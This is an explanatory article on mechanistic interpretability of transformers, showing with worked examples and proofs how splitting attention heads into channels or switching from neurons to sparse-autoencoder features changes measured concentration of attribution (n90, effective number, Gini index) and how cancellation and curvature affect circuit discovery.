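# How the choice of units changes measured concentration of attribution in transformers

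## What are the units of a transformer graph, and when is attribution concentrated?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Attribution divides the credit for such an output among the network's internal parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what computations a trained network performs, use attribution to look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts, with the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. Attribution is concentrated when a few parts get most of the credit, and diffuse when many parts share it.

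Any claim that attribution is concentrated depends on the choice of units, which are the parts of the model that each receive their own attribution score. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge between two nodes when the output of one is a direct input to the other. The nodes can be chosen freely, from whole layers down to single neurons at each token position. Because the same neuron at two token positions makes two nodes, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model.

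### Where each unit sits

The model turns each token into a vector and then keeps one running vector per token position. This is the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (a multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network), and each adds its output to the stream:

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

Here $r^{(i)}$ is the stream after layer $i$, $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output and $m^{(i)}$ is the MLP output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream is only the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added, with no processing of its own. It therefore makes sense to credit the terms separately.

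An attention layer moves information between positions through several heads. Each head weights the current and earlier positions, mixes vectors drawn from them and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Programmers usually implement this by stacking the heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals a sum over heads, $\sum_h W_O^{h} r^{h}$, where $r^{h}$ is the result of head $h$ and $W_O^{h}$ is its output matrix. Each head's contribution is therefore an exact term in the layer's output. Each head works in a small space, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and can be split further into those channels.

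An MLP block works at each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes them through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, the down projection. The numbers after the nonlinearity and before the down projection are the neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions. The down projection outputs one number per stream dimension, and these numbers are the output coordinates.

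Papers use the word "neuron" both for activations inside the MLP and for coordinates of layer outputs, which has caused confusion. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) defines a neuron in a footnote as any direction aligned with the axes of an activation space, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. Its "neuron circuits" therefore contain output coordinates of MLP and attention layers and entries of the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) restricts the comparison to activations inside the MLP. The MLP's nonlinearity acts on each of these activations separately, so their axes matter to the network's computation. The residual stream has no such preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate it, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's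 behaviour. A rotation by 45 degrees turns a contribution of (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), spreading it from one output coordinate to two while leaving the computation unchanged.

Learned features give a further way to cut things up. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

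The $v_i$ are the features' directions, the $f_i$ are how strongly each feature is active, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the dictionary fails to capture, which enters the graph as an error node. For Pythia-70M, a small open language model, Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries with 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. An SAE feature is a direction that can run across all the neurons or heads, so going from neurons to features is a change of basis rather than a finer division of the same parts. A transcoder instead takes the input of an MLP and learns to imitate its output, so its hidden units replace the neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer version, whose features can also write to the MLP outputs of later layers.

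Edges and routes can also be units of attribution. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has weight $a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is a virtual weight that sums every linear path between the two through attention heads and the residual stream, so one edge can combine many paths. A route is a chain of edges from an input token to the output. Elhage and colleagues expand the product of layers into a sum with one term per route. With attention patterns held fixed, one attention layer of 12 heads gives 13 routes, including the one that skips every head, and two such layers give $13^2 = 169$.

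The table below compares the units in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a 768-dimensional residual stream. Counts are per token position.

| Unit | Where it sits | Number in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block | one per layer | 12 |
| Attention head | inside an attention layer | 144 |
| MLP output coordinate | after the down projection | 9,216 |
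| Neuron | after the nonlinearity, before the down projection | 36,864 |
| SAE feature | a direction in some activation vector | depends on the dictionary |
| Transcoder feature | between an MLP's input and its output | depends on the dictionary |
| Edge | between two units | grows with the number of pairs |
| Route | from an input token to the output | multiplies with each layer |

### From two prompts to an attribution score

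To score a unit, a researcher needs a number that measures the behaviour and, usually, a second prompt on which the behaviour differs. Marks and colleagues take "The teacher" as the clean input and "The teachers" as the altered one. Their metric is the difference in log probability between the two verbs:

$$m(x) = \log P(\text{are} \mid x) - \log P(\text{is} \mid x)$$

A competent model gives a negative $m$ on "The teacher". Now run the model on that prompt again, but overwrite the activation $a$ of a single unit with the value it had on "The teachers", and let everything downstream recompute. The ablation effect of the unit is the change in the metric:

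$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{alt}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

The "do" marks an intervention, and the procedure is called activation patching. If the unit encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, the patch raises $m$, so a positive effect means the unit had been moving the model towards "is". If there is no altered prompt, one can set the activation to zero instead.

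This takes a separate run of the model for every unit, which is hopeless for billions of nodes. Attribution patching replaces the runs with a first-order estimate, the gradient of the metric times the change in activation:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}}(a) = \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a=a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{alt}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

If a neuron's activation goes from 0.2 on one prompt to 1.2 on the other, and the gradient at the clean value is 0.5, the neuron's score is (1.2 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.5. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all units.

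The estimate extends a straight line from the clean activation, and it fails where the true curve bends. Suppose the metric depends on a unit through $\max(0, a-1)$, and the activation goes from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2. The gradient at 0 is zero, so the first-order score is zero as well. Integrated gradients repairs this by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations:

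$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}}(a) = (a_{\text{alt}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \nabla_a m\,\Big|_{\frac{k}{N}a_{\text{clean}} + \left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)a_{\text{alt}}}$$

With $N = 10$, the number Marks and colleagues use, seven of the ten points in the example have a gradient of 1, and the score is 2.1. As $N$ grows, the score approaches the exact effect of patching that one unit, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. This method is slower because it cannot treat two units in the same pass when one is downstream of the other. Marks and colleagues found that the faster estimate was good for most SAE features and error nodes but too low for the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients throughout their experiments.

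Comparing scores across papers requires checking how each paper computes them. Arora and colleagues subtract the activations in the opposite order, but they also put the correct verb first in the metric, so the two reversals cancel and a positive score still marks a helpful unit. They also list several procedures called integrated gradients. Some move the input embeddings gradually from one prompt to the other, and others move only the activation of the unit under study.

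### Concentration of scores and concentration of function

Once every unit has a score, the obvious thing to do is to sort the units by absolute value and see how much of the total the top ones hold:

$$S(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} |s_{(i)}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |s_{(i)}|}$$

If five units have attribution scores of 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the top two hold 80% of the total and the top three hold 90%. The number of units needed to reach 90%, called n90, is therefore 3. The effective number and the Gini index summarize the same scores in other ways. None of these measures how good the model or the explanation is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a training run that scored far below related runs on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but had an n90 of 1, the lowest possible value. The paper also reports that n90 falls as the model becomes more confident in its output,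 so n90 values from prompts of unequal difficulty are not comparable.

Functional concentration is about how few units suffice to reproduce the behaviour when all the others lose their information. The standard test is mean ablation. One picks a circuit $C$ and runs the model with every unit outside $C$ fixed at its average over a dataset. The average keeps what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, and removes what sets them apart, such as whether the subject is plural. Zero is a simpler value to use, but it may force activations unlike any the model normally produces. Write $m(C)$ for the average metric under this treatment, with the correct verb now counting as positive, $m(M)$ for the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with every unit ablated. Then

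$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$$\text{circuit completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The second formula, completeness, computes the same fraction for the model that remains after one ablates the circuit. If the intact model has a metric of 3.0, the fully ablated model 0.2 and the circuit alone 2.3, the faithfulness is 2.1/2.8, or 0.75. If ablating the circuit leaves a metric of 0.9, the completeness is 0.7/2.8, or 0.25. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Writers on integrated gradients use the same word for an unrelated property, that the scores add up to the output. Faithfulness can exceed 1, since some of the ablated units may have lowered the metric in the intact model.

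A single circuit gives only one point on the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. For agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like ..."), Marks and colleagues drew a circuit of 86 nodes, few enough to annotate by hand, and its faithfulness was 0.21. To see how concentrated a behaviour is, one ranks the units by score, keeps the top $k$, measures faithfulness, and repeats with a larger $k$. If faithfulness rises quickly while $k$ is still small, few units carry the behaviour. One can then compare two kinds of unit by the circuit size each needs to reach the same faithfulness, say 0.8. It also helps to check what the researchers left out of the test. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 upwards, because units in the earliest layers respond to particular words that may not recur in the held-out prompts.

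Such a curve gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit, since a better ranking might reach the same height with fewer units. Arora and colleagues got smaller circuits from the same MLP neurons by switching from integrated gradients to RelP, a method that replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear ones before taking a gradient. So when the curve for features lies above the curve for neurons, part of the gap may come from a scoring method that suits features better.

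Whether the horizontal axis shows the number of units or the fraction kept matters as much. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a common test for circuit-finding methods, averages faithfulness over the fraction of edges kept, while Arora and colleagues plot their main comparison of neurons and features against the number of units. In GPT-2 small, 14 heads are about a tenth of all heads, and 369 neurons are 1% of all neurons. If each set reproduced some behaviour equally well, the neuron circuit would be about 26 times as large by count but a tenth as large as a fraction.

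### How high scores and small circuits come apart

The units with the highest attribution scores are often nearly the same as the units that reproduce the behaviour. The two sets can differ because the scores are local linear estimates and because units interact when several are ablated together.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect of a patch as the first-order score plus a correction for curvature:

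$$\Delta = \nabla_a m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. They took the five components with the largest true effects in each setting and measured the average error of their scores as a share of the range of true effects. It was 7% for Gemma-2-2B on a task of comparing numbers, 18% for GPT-2 on working out which of two named people receives an object, and 69% for Pythia-410M on recalling facts. Most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network and not from the unit's own activation function, so inspecting the unit does not reveal the problem. In the worst of these cases integrated gradients with ten steps still left an error of 64%. That is odd, given that the averaged gradient should close in on the exact effect of a single patch, and it suggests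 that something besides curvature is at work there.

For circuits, it matters which units are included. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, which detects repeated tokens, ranks 7th by true effect on the task with the two names but 27th by first-order score, so a circuit of the top 20 heads by that score would leave it out. Kramár and colleagues describe two ways this happens. An attention weight may be saturated, so that its gradient is close to zero even though a real change of input would change the weight a lot. Or a unit's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers may almost cancel, in which case a small error in either can shrink the estimate to a tiny fraction of the true value. Both mechanisms hide important units, which can make attribution look more concentrated than it is. The error also varies with the kind of unit. Zhang and Wang's correction for curvature reduced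 it substantially for attention heads but by only 2–7% for neurons measured after the nonlinearity, where behaviour was already close to linear. Comparing heads with neurons on first-order scores therefore means comparing estimates of different accuracy.

Interactions between units would remain a problem even if every score were exact. Suppose a behaviour depends on two units through $\max(a, b)$, with both at 1 on the clean prompt and 0 when ablated. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero, but ablating both removes the whole behaviour. The circuit $\{a\}$ has a perfect faithfulness of 1 but also the worst possible completeness, 1, because $b$ alone still produces the full behaviour when $a$ is ablated. This is why both faithfulness and completeness are measured. If the behaviour depends on the product $ab$ instead, each unit has an ablation effect equal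 to the whole behaviour, so the scores add up to twice the total, and a circuit containing only one of the units has a faithfulness of 0.

In general, patching units $i$ and $j$ together adds a cross term $\delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\,\delta_j$ that neither unit's own score contains. Zhang and Wang omit these terms because the number of computations needed to measure them grows with the square of the number of units. The neurons of GPT-2 small form about 680 million pairs at a single token position. The choice of units determines which interactions the individual scores include. A head's ablation effect includes the interactions among its 64 channels, but splitting the head into smaller units leaves the interactions between those units out of scores measured one unit at a time.

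The architecture also does not determine the right way to divide a transformer into units. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines transformers trained on sequences with several independent hidden factors, so that the correct computation is known in advance. The models kept the factors in separate directions of the residual stream, but the attention circuits that updated them did not have to be separate, because the task constrains only the sum of the heads' contributions. A head that is hard to interpret on its own may perform several functions or part of one, or it may be the wrong unit to analyze.

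Splitting a head into its channels can either concentrate attribution or spread it out. If only one of 64 channels matters, splitting isolates it and drops the rest, but if all 64 carry a little of the same signal, splitting turns one important unit into 64 weak ones. In *Through the Looking Glass*, n90, the number of units needed to hold 90% of the credit, is more than twice as large for channels as for whole heads. Influence is therefore more spread out by raw count, but it may well be more concentrated as a fraction of the units available, since there are far more channels than heads. This result doesn't show whether a smaller piece of the network would reproduce the behaviour.

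## What does changing the units do to a concentration measure by arithmetic alone?

When n90, the number of units needed to hold 90% of the credit, more than doubles from heads to channels, part of the rise is arithmetic. If no score is negative, splitting units into parts can never lower n90. If every unit splits into the same number of parts, the fraction of units needed can never rise. The same attribution can therefore look more spread out by count but more concentrated by fraction. Real scores often break the conditions for these rules, and neither rule applies to a move from neurons to learned features.

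### Four measures of the same scores

Let $p_i = |s_i| / \sum_j |s_j|$ be the share of unit $i$, where $s_i$ is its attribution score. Take four heads with shares of 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05. The first two hold exactly 0.9, so n90 is 2, and as a fraction of all units it is 2/4, or 50%. (A naive program may return 3, because 0.7 + 0.2 comes out slightly below 0.9 in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.)

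One weakness of n90 is that it ignores how the top units divide the credit among themselves. Shares of 0.45 and 0.45 at the top would also give 2. Entropy uses every share:

$$H(p) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{1}{p_i}$$

where a share of zero contributes nothing. The mathematics book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves that $H$ lies between 0, when one unit has everything, and $\log n$, when all $n$ units have equal shares. Taking the exponential turns this into a count. The effective number $\exp(H)$ is the number of equally important units that would have the same entropy, and ecologists use it in the same way to measure the diversity of species. For the four heads $H$ is 0.871 and the effective number is 2.39.

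The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, sort the scores from smallest to largest and define it as

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_{(k)}\,\frac{n-k+\tfrac12}{n}$$

$G$ is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve that plots the cumulative share of wealth against the fraction of the population. It is 0 when all units are equal and $1 - 1/n$ when one unit has everything, so the maximum for four heads is 0.75. The heads in the example have a $G$ of 0.525.

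Measures with the same name may be calculated differently. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, apply entropy and the Gini index to the scores that link an SAE feature to each token in the vocabulary. Their Gini formula is a rearrangement of the one above, but they compute it from only the $k$ highest scores, so lower scores have no effect on it. They compute entropy after a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Doubling every score therefore changes the entropy, and a score of zero still gets a positive share because $e^0 = 1$. These choices suit their purpose of finding features that promote a few related tokens, but the resulting entropy is not comparable with an entropy of plain shares.

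### Silent units and copies

Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures of sparsity against six criteria, most of which they took from the study of inequality:

- **Robin Hood:** moving wealth from a richer person to a poorer one, without swapping their places, lowers sparsity.
- **Scaling:** multiplying everyone's wealth by the same factor changes nothing.
- **Rising Tide:** giving everyone the same extra amount lowers sparsity.
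- **Cloning:** merging a population with an identical copy of itself changes nothing.
- **Bill Gates:** making one person richer and richer raises sparsity.
- **Babies:** adding people who own nothing raises sparsity.

Only the Gini index met all six. A later paper, *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025), lists the PQ Index, a measure built from a ratio of two norms, as also meeting all six.

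Babies and Cloning matter most when the units change. Babies covers units that score zero, such as dictionary features that are inactive on a prompt. Suppose someone adds four heads with scores of zero to the example. n90 is still 2, and *Bounds on the Entropy of a Function of a Random Variable* (2017) notes that adding zeros to a distribution does not affect its entropy. But n90 as a fraction of the number of heads drops from 50% to 25%, and the Gini index rises from 0.525 to 0.763. A researcher could therefore make attribution look sparser on these last two measures by adding inactive units to the list of candidates.

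In cloning, every unit divides evenly into $m$ parts, so the list of parts is $m$ copies of the original list with each value divided by $m$. The Gini index does not change, and the effective number becomes exactly $m$ times as large. n90 also grows $m$-fold, apart from rounding. For example, all five of five equal units are needed to reach 90%, but after each splits in half, 9 of the 10 are enough.

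| Measure | Four heads | Their sixteen parts (below) | Effect of adding silent units | Effect of dividing every unit evenly into $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n90 | 2 | 5 | none | about $m$ times as large |
| n90 as a fraction | 50% | 31% | falls | roughly none |
| Effective number | 2.39 | 5.22 | none | exactly $m$ times as large |
| Effective number as a fraction | 60% | 33% | falls | none |
| Gini index | 0.525 | 0.744 | rises | none |

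The Shannon entropy of plain shares, with its sign reversed so that higher means sparser, passes four of the six criteria in Hurley and Rickard's comparison. It fails only Cloning and Babies, as expected of a measure that counts units. The two measures based on Shannon entropy in the comparison itself fail all six, but Hurley and Rickard compute one from the squares of the scores and the other from scores that do not add up to 1. Those failures are therefore not a reason to avoid entropy altogether.

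The Hoyer measure, the runner-up in Hurley and Rickard's comparison, compares the sum of the scores with the square root of the sum of their squares and adjusts for the length of the list. It fails only Cloning, a criterion that Hurley and Rickard consider debatable for some applications, but that failure is serious when comparing units of different sizes. Dividing each of the four heads into four equal parts lowers their Hoyer score from 0.63 to 0.42. The score therefore neither quadruples, as a count of units would, nor stays the same, as a fraction of units would.

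### Why splitting raises the count and lowers the fraction

A refinement splits each unit into parts that add up to it. Suppose all scores are non-negative, and split the four heads of the example into four parts each:

- 0.7 becomes 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0
- 0.2 becomes 0.15, 0.05, 0 and 0
- the first 0.05 becomes 0.05, 0, 0 and 0
- the second 0.05 becomes 0.05, 0, 0 and 0

The four largest parts are 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, which add up to 0.85. One more part of 0.05 brings the total to 0.9, so n90 is now 5 of 16. The count has risen from 2 to 5, and the fraction has fallen from 50% to 31%.

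The count can never fall. Take the $k$ largest parts after the split. They come from at most $k$ of the original units, and since no part is negative, they hold no more than those units do in full. Those units in turn hold no more than the $k$ largest units:

$$\text{top } k \text{ parts} \;\le\; \text{the units they came from} \;\le\; \text{top } k \text{ units}$$

If $k$ parts reach 90%, then $k$ units reach it too, so n90 for the parts is at least n90 for the units. The same argument holds for any other threshold and when some units split into more parts than others.

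For the effective number, the proof uses the chain rule of entropy. Let $w_i$ be the share of unit $i$, and let $q_{ij}$ be the fraction of that unit's score that goes to its part $j$. The part's share of the total is $w_i q_{ij}$, and its logarithm splits into two terms:

$$\log\frac{1}{w_i q_{ij}} = \log\frac{1}{w_i} + \log\frac{1}{q_{ij}}$$

Averaging both sides over all the parts, with their shares as weights, gives

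$$H(\text{parts}) = H(w) + \sum_i w_i\,H(q_i)$$

*Entropy and Diversity* illustrates the chain rule for entropy with a coin toss that decides whether to roll a die or draw a card. The entropy of the outcome is 1 bit for the coin, plus half of $\log_2 6$ for the die and half of $\log_2 52$ for the card. Similarly, when units are split into parts, the entropy of the parts is the entropy of the units plus the average entropy within them, weighted by each unit's share of the total score. Entropy is never negative, so splitting can't lower $H$ or $\exp(H)$. They stay the same only if each unit with a positive score has its whole score in one part.

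In the example, the first head's split adds 0.7 × 0.956 to $H$ and the second head's adds 0.2 × 0.562. The last two heads aren't split, so they add nothing. $H$ rises from 0.871 to 1.653, and the effective number from 2.39 to 5.22. The same split has a larger effect when the head's share is larger. Halving the head with a share of 0.7 would multiply the effective number by $2^{0.7}$, or 1.62, while halving one of the small heads would multiply it by only 1.04.

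*Bounds on the Entropy of a Function of a Random Variable* shows that when several outcomes of a random variable merge into one, the new distribution majorizes the old one. This means that for every $k$, the new top $k$ outcomes hold at least as much probability as the old top $k$, and that entropy cannot rise. Grouping neurons into blocks therefore always makes non-negative attribution look at least as concentrated when concentration is measured by the share in a fixed number of units.

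If every unit also splits into the same number $m$ of parts, the fraction of units needed to hold 90% of the attribution cannot rise. The top n90 units hold at least 90%, so their $m$ times n90 parts do too. The new n90 is therefore at most $m$ times the old one, while the total number of units is exactly $m$ times as large. The effective number also grows by at most a factor of $m$, because the entropy inside a unit of $m$ parts is at most $\log m$.

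The proof that the Gini index cannot fall starts from an even split. If every unit divides into $m$ equal parts, the index stays the same, by Cloning and Scaling. If a unit's parts are unequal in the real split, at least one is above the unit's average and at least one is below it. Moving score from the higher part to the lower one until one of them reaches the average is a Robin Hood transfer, so it lowers the index. At most $m-1$ such transfers make all the parts of the unit equal. The real split therefore has an index at least as high as the even split, and hence at least as high as the original units. The argument uses only the Cloning, Scaling and Robin Hood properties, so it also covers the PQ Index.

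Units don't always split into the same number of parts. In GPT-2 small, an attention head has 64 channels but an MLP block has 3,072 neurons. In an extreme case, the 12 MLP blocks share all of the attribution equally and the 144 heads have none. Reaching 90% of the attribution then takes 11 of the 156 units, or 7%. If each block's score is spread evenly over its neurons, it takes 33,178 of the 46,080 neurons and channels, or 72%. The fraction rises tenfold because most of the new units come from the MLP blocks, which have all of the attribution.

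With equal splitting, then, a paper can correctly describe the same attribution as spread more thinly, because n90 rose from 2 to 5, or as sparser, because n90 fell from 50% to 31% of the units. Neither direction of change is evidence about the model, but how far n90 moved within its possible range is. In the example, the new n90 had to be between 2, if each head kept its score in one part, and 8, which is four times the old value. For heads split into 64 channels, the new count can be from 1 to 64 times the old one.

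All of this assumes that the scores of the parts add up to the score of the whole. First-order attribution patching satisfies this for a head and its channels, because the gradient times the change in activation is a sum over channels. Ablation effects measured one unit at a time need not add up, as in the earlier example of the product $ab$.

### How cancellation breaks the rule

Attribution scores can be positive or negative, so a unit with a small score may have large parts that nearly cancel. Suppose ten heads contribute 1 each to a logit. Each has a share of 0.1, so n90 is 9 and the effective number is 10. Now suppose we split one head into two parts that contribute +100 and −99. The model hasn't changed, and the logit is still 10. But the absolute scores now add up to 208, and the two large parts account for 199 of that, or 96%. So n90 falls to 2 and the effective number falls to about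 2.6.

The proof fails here because it requires the parts to hold no more than the unit they came from, but the parts have a combined absolute score of 199 and the head has a score of 1. This problem can be detected by comparing the sum of absolute scores before and after the split. If the totals match, no unit contains parts of opposite sign and the refinement result holds exactly. If the total grows, the increase is the amount that had cancelled within the larger units.

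The rule holds again if we score each head by the sum of the absolute scores of its parts. The split head then scores 199 and the others 1 each, so n90 is 1 for heads and 2 for parts. In the fall from 9 to 2, counting the hidden cancellation lowers n90 from 9 to 1, and the split itself then raises it to 2, as the theorem requires.

Cancellation also makes it unclear what the 90% should be a percentage of. *Through the Looking Glass* compares three totals: the net sum of the signed contributions, the sum of the positive ones, and the sum of absolute values. In a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 46,080 neurons and attention channels, the median n90 over 115 predictions was 53 with the net total, 11,974 with the positive total and 23,971 with the absolute total. The contributions against the predicted token totalled a median of twenty times the net, so they cancelled almost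 all of the contributions towards it.

The paper argues that the net count is the right one because the opposing contributions are mostly a side effect of how the model organizes its residual stream, not a competing circuit. Part of the evidence comes from removing units. Removing the top 16 by signed contribution lowered the predicted token's logit by 5.1 times the average change in other tokens' logits. Removing the top 16 by absolute contribution gave a ratio of 2.9. This is a good reason to rank units by signed score, but it doesn't show which total to use, because the net count and the positive count use the same ranking and differ only in where they stop.

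They stop in very different places. If the opposing contributions are twenty times the net, the positive ones are twenty-one times the net, so the 53 components hold only about 4% of the positive total. The running sum passes the net soon after that and keeps climbing until the negative contributions bring it back down. This helps explain why the count hardly depends on the threshold. In the paper's results for five models, raising the threshold from 90% to 99% increased the median count by only 16–25%. A net n90 of 53 is a legitimate statistic, but it is not the number of components that hold 90% of the credit in the sense used for the four heads. The refinement result does not apply to it either, as in the example with +100 and −99, where the net n90 falls from 9 to 1.

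The smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour can shrink for a similar reason. Keeping a set of whole heads is the same intervention as keeping all of their parts, so if every head splits into the same number of parts, the smallest circuit of parts never takes up a larger fraction of the units than the smallest circuit of heads. It may also contain fewer units, because it can keep some parts of a head and leave out the parts that oppose them. Suppose the tenth head splits into +9 and −8, and the metric is the sum of the contributions. Keeping the +9 part and setting everything else to zero gives a faithfulness of 0.9, which would otherwise take nine whole heads.

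### A change of basis is not a refinement

Channels are parts of heads and neurons are parts of MLP blocks, but SAE features are not parts of neurons, so switching from neurons to features is not a refinement. If four neurons each have an activation of 1 and a gradient of 1/4, each has an attribution score of 1/4, and all four are needed to reach 90% of the total. The same activations can be described by a single feature with direction $v = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Its activation is 2, its gradient is 1/2, and its score is 1. The three directions at right angles to it have activations of zero. So n90 drops from 4 to 1 with no negative scores, which cannot happen under a refinement.

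The reason is that a change of basis splits the units and then merges the pieces in a different way. Write the activation of neuron $i$ as a sum over features, with $f_j$ the activation of feature $j$, $v_{ji}$ the entry of its direction at neuron $i$, and $g_i$ the gradient of the metric at that neuron. If scores are gradient times activation, each pair of neuron and feature has a contribution of

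$$c_{ij} = g_i\,v_{ji}\,f_j$$

These form a grid with one row per neuron and one column per feature, plus columns for the constant and the reconstruction error. The row sums are the neurons' scores and the column sums are the features' scores. If no cell is negative, splitting the neurons' scores into cells (a refinement) cannot lower n90, and adding the cells up into features' scores (a merger) cannot raise it. In the example, the first step leaves n90 at 4 and the second lowers it to 1. With real activations, many cells are negative, so cancellation can move n90 in either direction.

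Switching from neurons to features can also make attribution less concentrated. Suppose only the first of four neurons matters, with an activation and a gradient of 1, while both are 0 for the other three. We can describe the same activations with four features at right angles to each other. One is the direction $v$ above, and the other three also have entries of ½ or −½, with two of each sign and ½ in the first place. Every feature then has an activation of 1/2, a gradient of 1/2 and a score of 1/4, so a behaviour that depended on one neuron now depends on four features. Conversely, when Liu and Deng set a single SAE feature to zero, they subtract its whole direction from the residual stream, which changes every coordinate where that direction is not zero.

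Refining non-negative scores changes concentration in a direction known in advance, but a change of basis can move it either way. Whether a behaviour needs fewer features than neurons depends on how the network arranges its computation and how well the dictionary matches it, so researchers have to measure this. They also have to compare counts, because fractions make large dictionaries look sparser. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as coordinates for Pythia-70M, so a behaviour that needed 20 of either would look 64 times as sparse in features when measured as a fraction of the available units.

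## What happens when attention heads and MLP blocks are split into smaller parts?

The best-known circuit in a language model consists of whole attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In this task, called indirect object identification, the right answer is the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads (18%) and sorted them into seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use this to reduce attention to "John", and others copy the remaining name to the output.

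Later work considered MLP blocks as well as heads for the circuit. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They ran six automatic methods on the same model and task, and compared each method's top 15 units with a reference list of 15 heads from the original work. The three gradient methods found 9 or 10 of these heads. Contextual decomposition, which splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part without using gradients, found none of the 15 heads. Its top 15 units included all 12 of GPT-2 small's MLP blocks.

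Its circuit still passed both of CircuitKIT's main tests. The patching test gives units outside the circuit the values they have on the altered prompt, and the ablation test sets them to zero. Both express the result as a fraction of the gap between the intact model's scores on the original and altered prompts. The circuit scored 0.89 with patching and 1.00 with ablation. But it contains about 109 of the model's 156 heads and blocks, so it could easily include the original heads, ranked below the top 15. The experiment therefore shows that methods disagree about which units matter most, but it doesn't establish whether a second, separate circuit exists.

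### From heads to channels

*Through the Looking Glass* isolates the effect of splitting heads by counting the same predictions twice, first with whole heads as the units and then with their channels. Its author, Mark Oskin, trained a model with the GPT-2 small architecture from eight random starts. Five runs reached normal quality, and he took his main measurements on this baseline. He also trained five variants with other types of MLP unit and examined twelve models from other developers, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

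The score in the paper is direct credit, the amount that a unit itself writes towards the predicted token:

$$\kappa_u = a_u \left\langle c_u,\; \gamma \odot \frac{U_t - \bar U}{\rho} \right\rangle, \qquad \sum_u \kappa_u = N$$

Here $a_u$ is the activation of a neuron or channel, and $c_u$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream per unit of activation. $U_t$ is the output vector of token $t$, $\bar U$ is the average output vector, and $\gamma$ and $\rho$ account for the model's final normalization. If a neuron's activation is 2 and its vector's projection onto the token's direction is 0.3, its score is 0.6. The total $N$ leaves out the direct contributions of the token and position embeddings.

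The median n90 for the net total falls from 53 with channels to 24 with whole heads, although the arithmetic of splitting does not guarantee a fall for net totals. Attention's share rises from 27% to 45%.

An invented example shows how both changes can come from the same merger. Suppose a logit of 10 has three sources:

- 20 neurons contribute 0.5 each.
- One head contributes 4, of which a single channel supplies 1 and the other 63 supply 3 in small amounts.
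- Many weak neurons together contribute −4.

With channels as units, reaching a total credit of 9 takes 17 units, the strong channel and 16 neurons. The 63 weak channels rank below the neurons, so they are left out. With whole heads as units, the head contributes a credit of 4, so only 10 neurons are needed, for a total of 11 units. Attention's share of the units rises from 1/17 to 1/11, and its share of the total credit rises from 1/9 to 4/9, although the model's computation is unchanged. Both shares rise because merging the channels includes the weak channels' credit, while the neurons stay separate.

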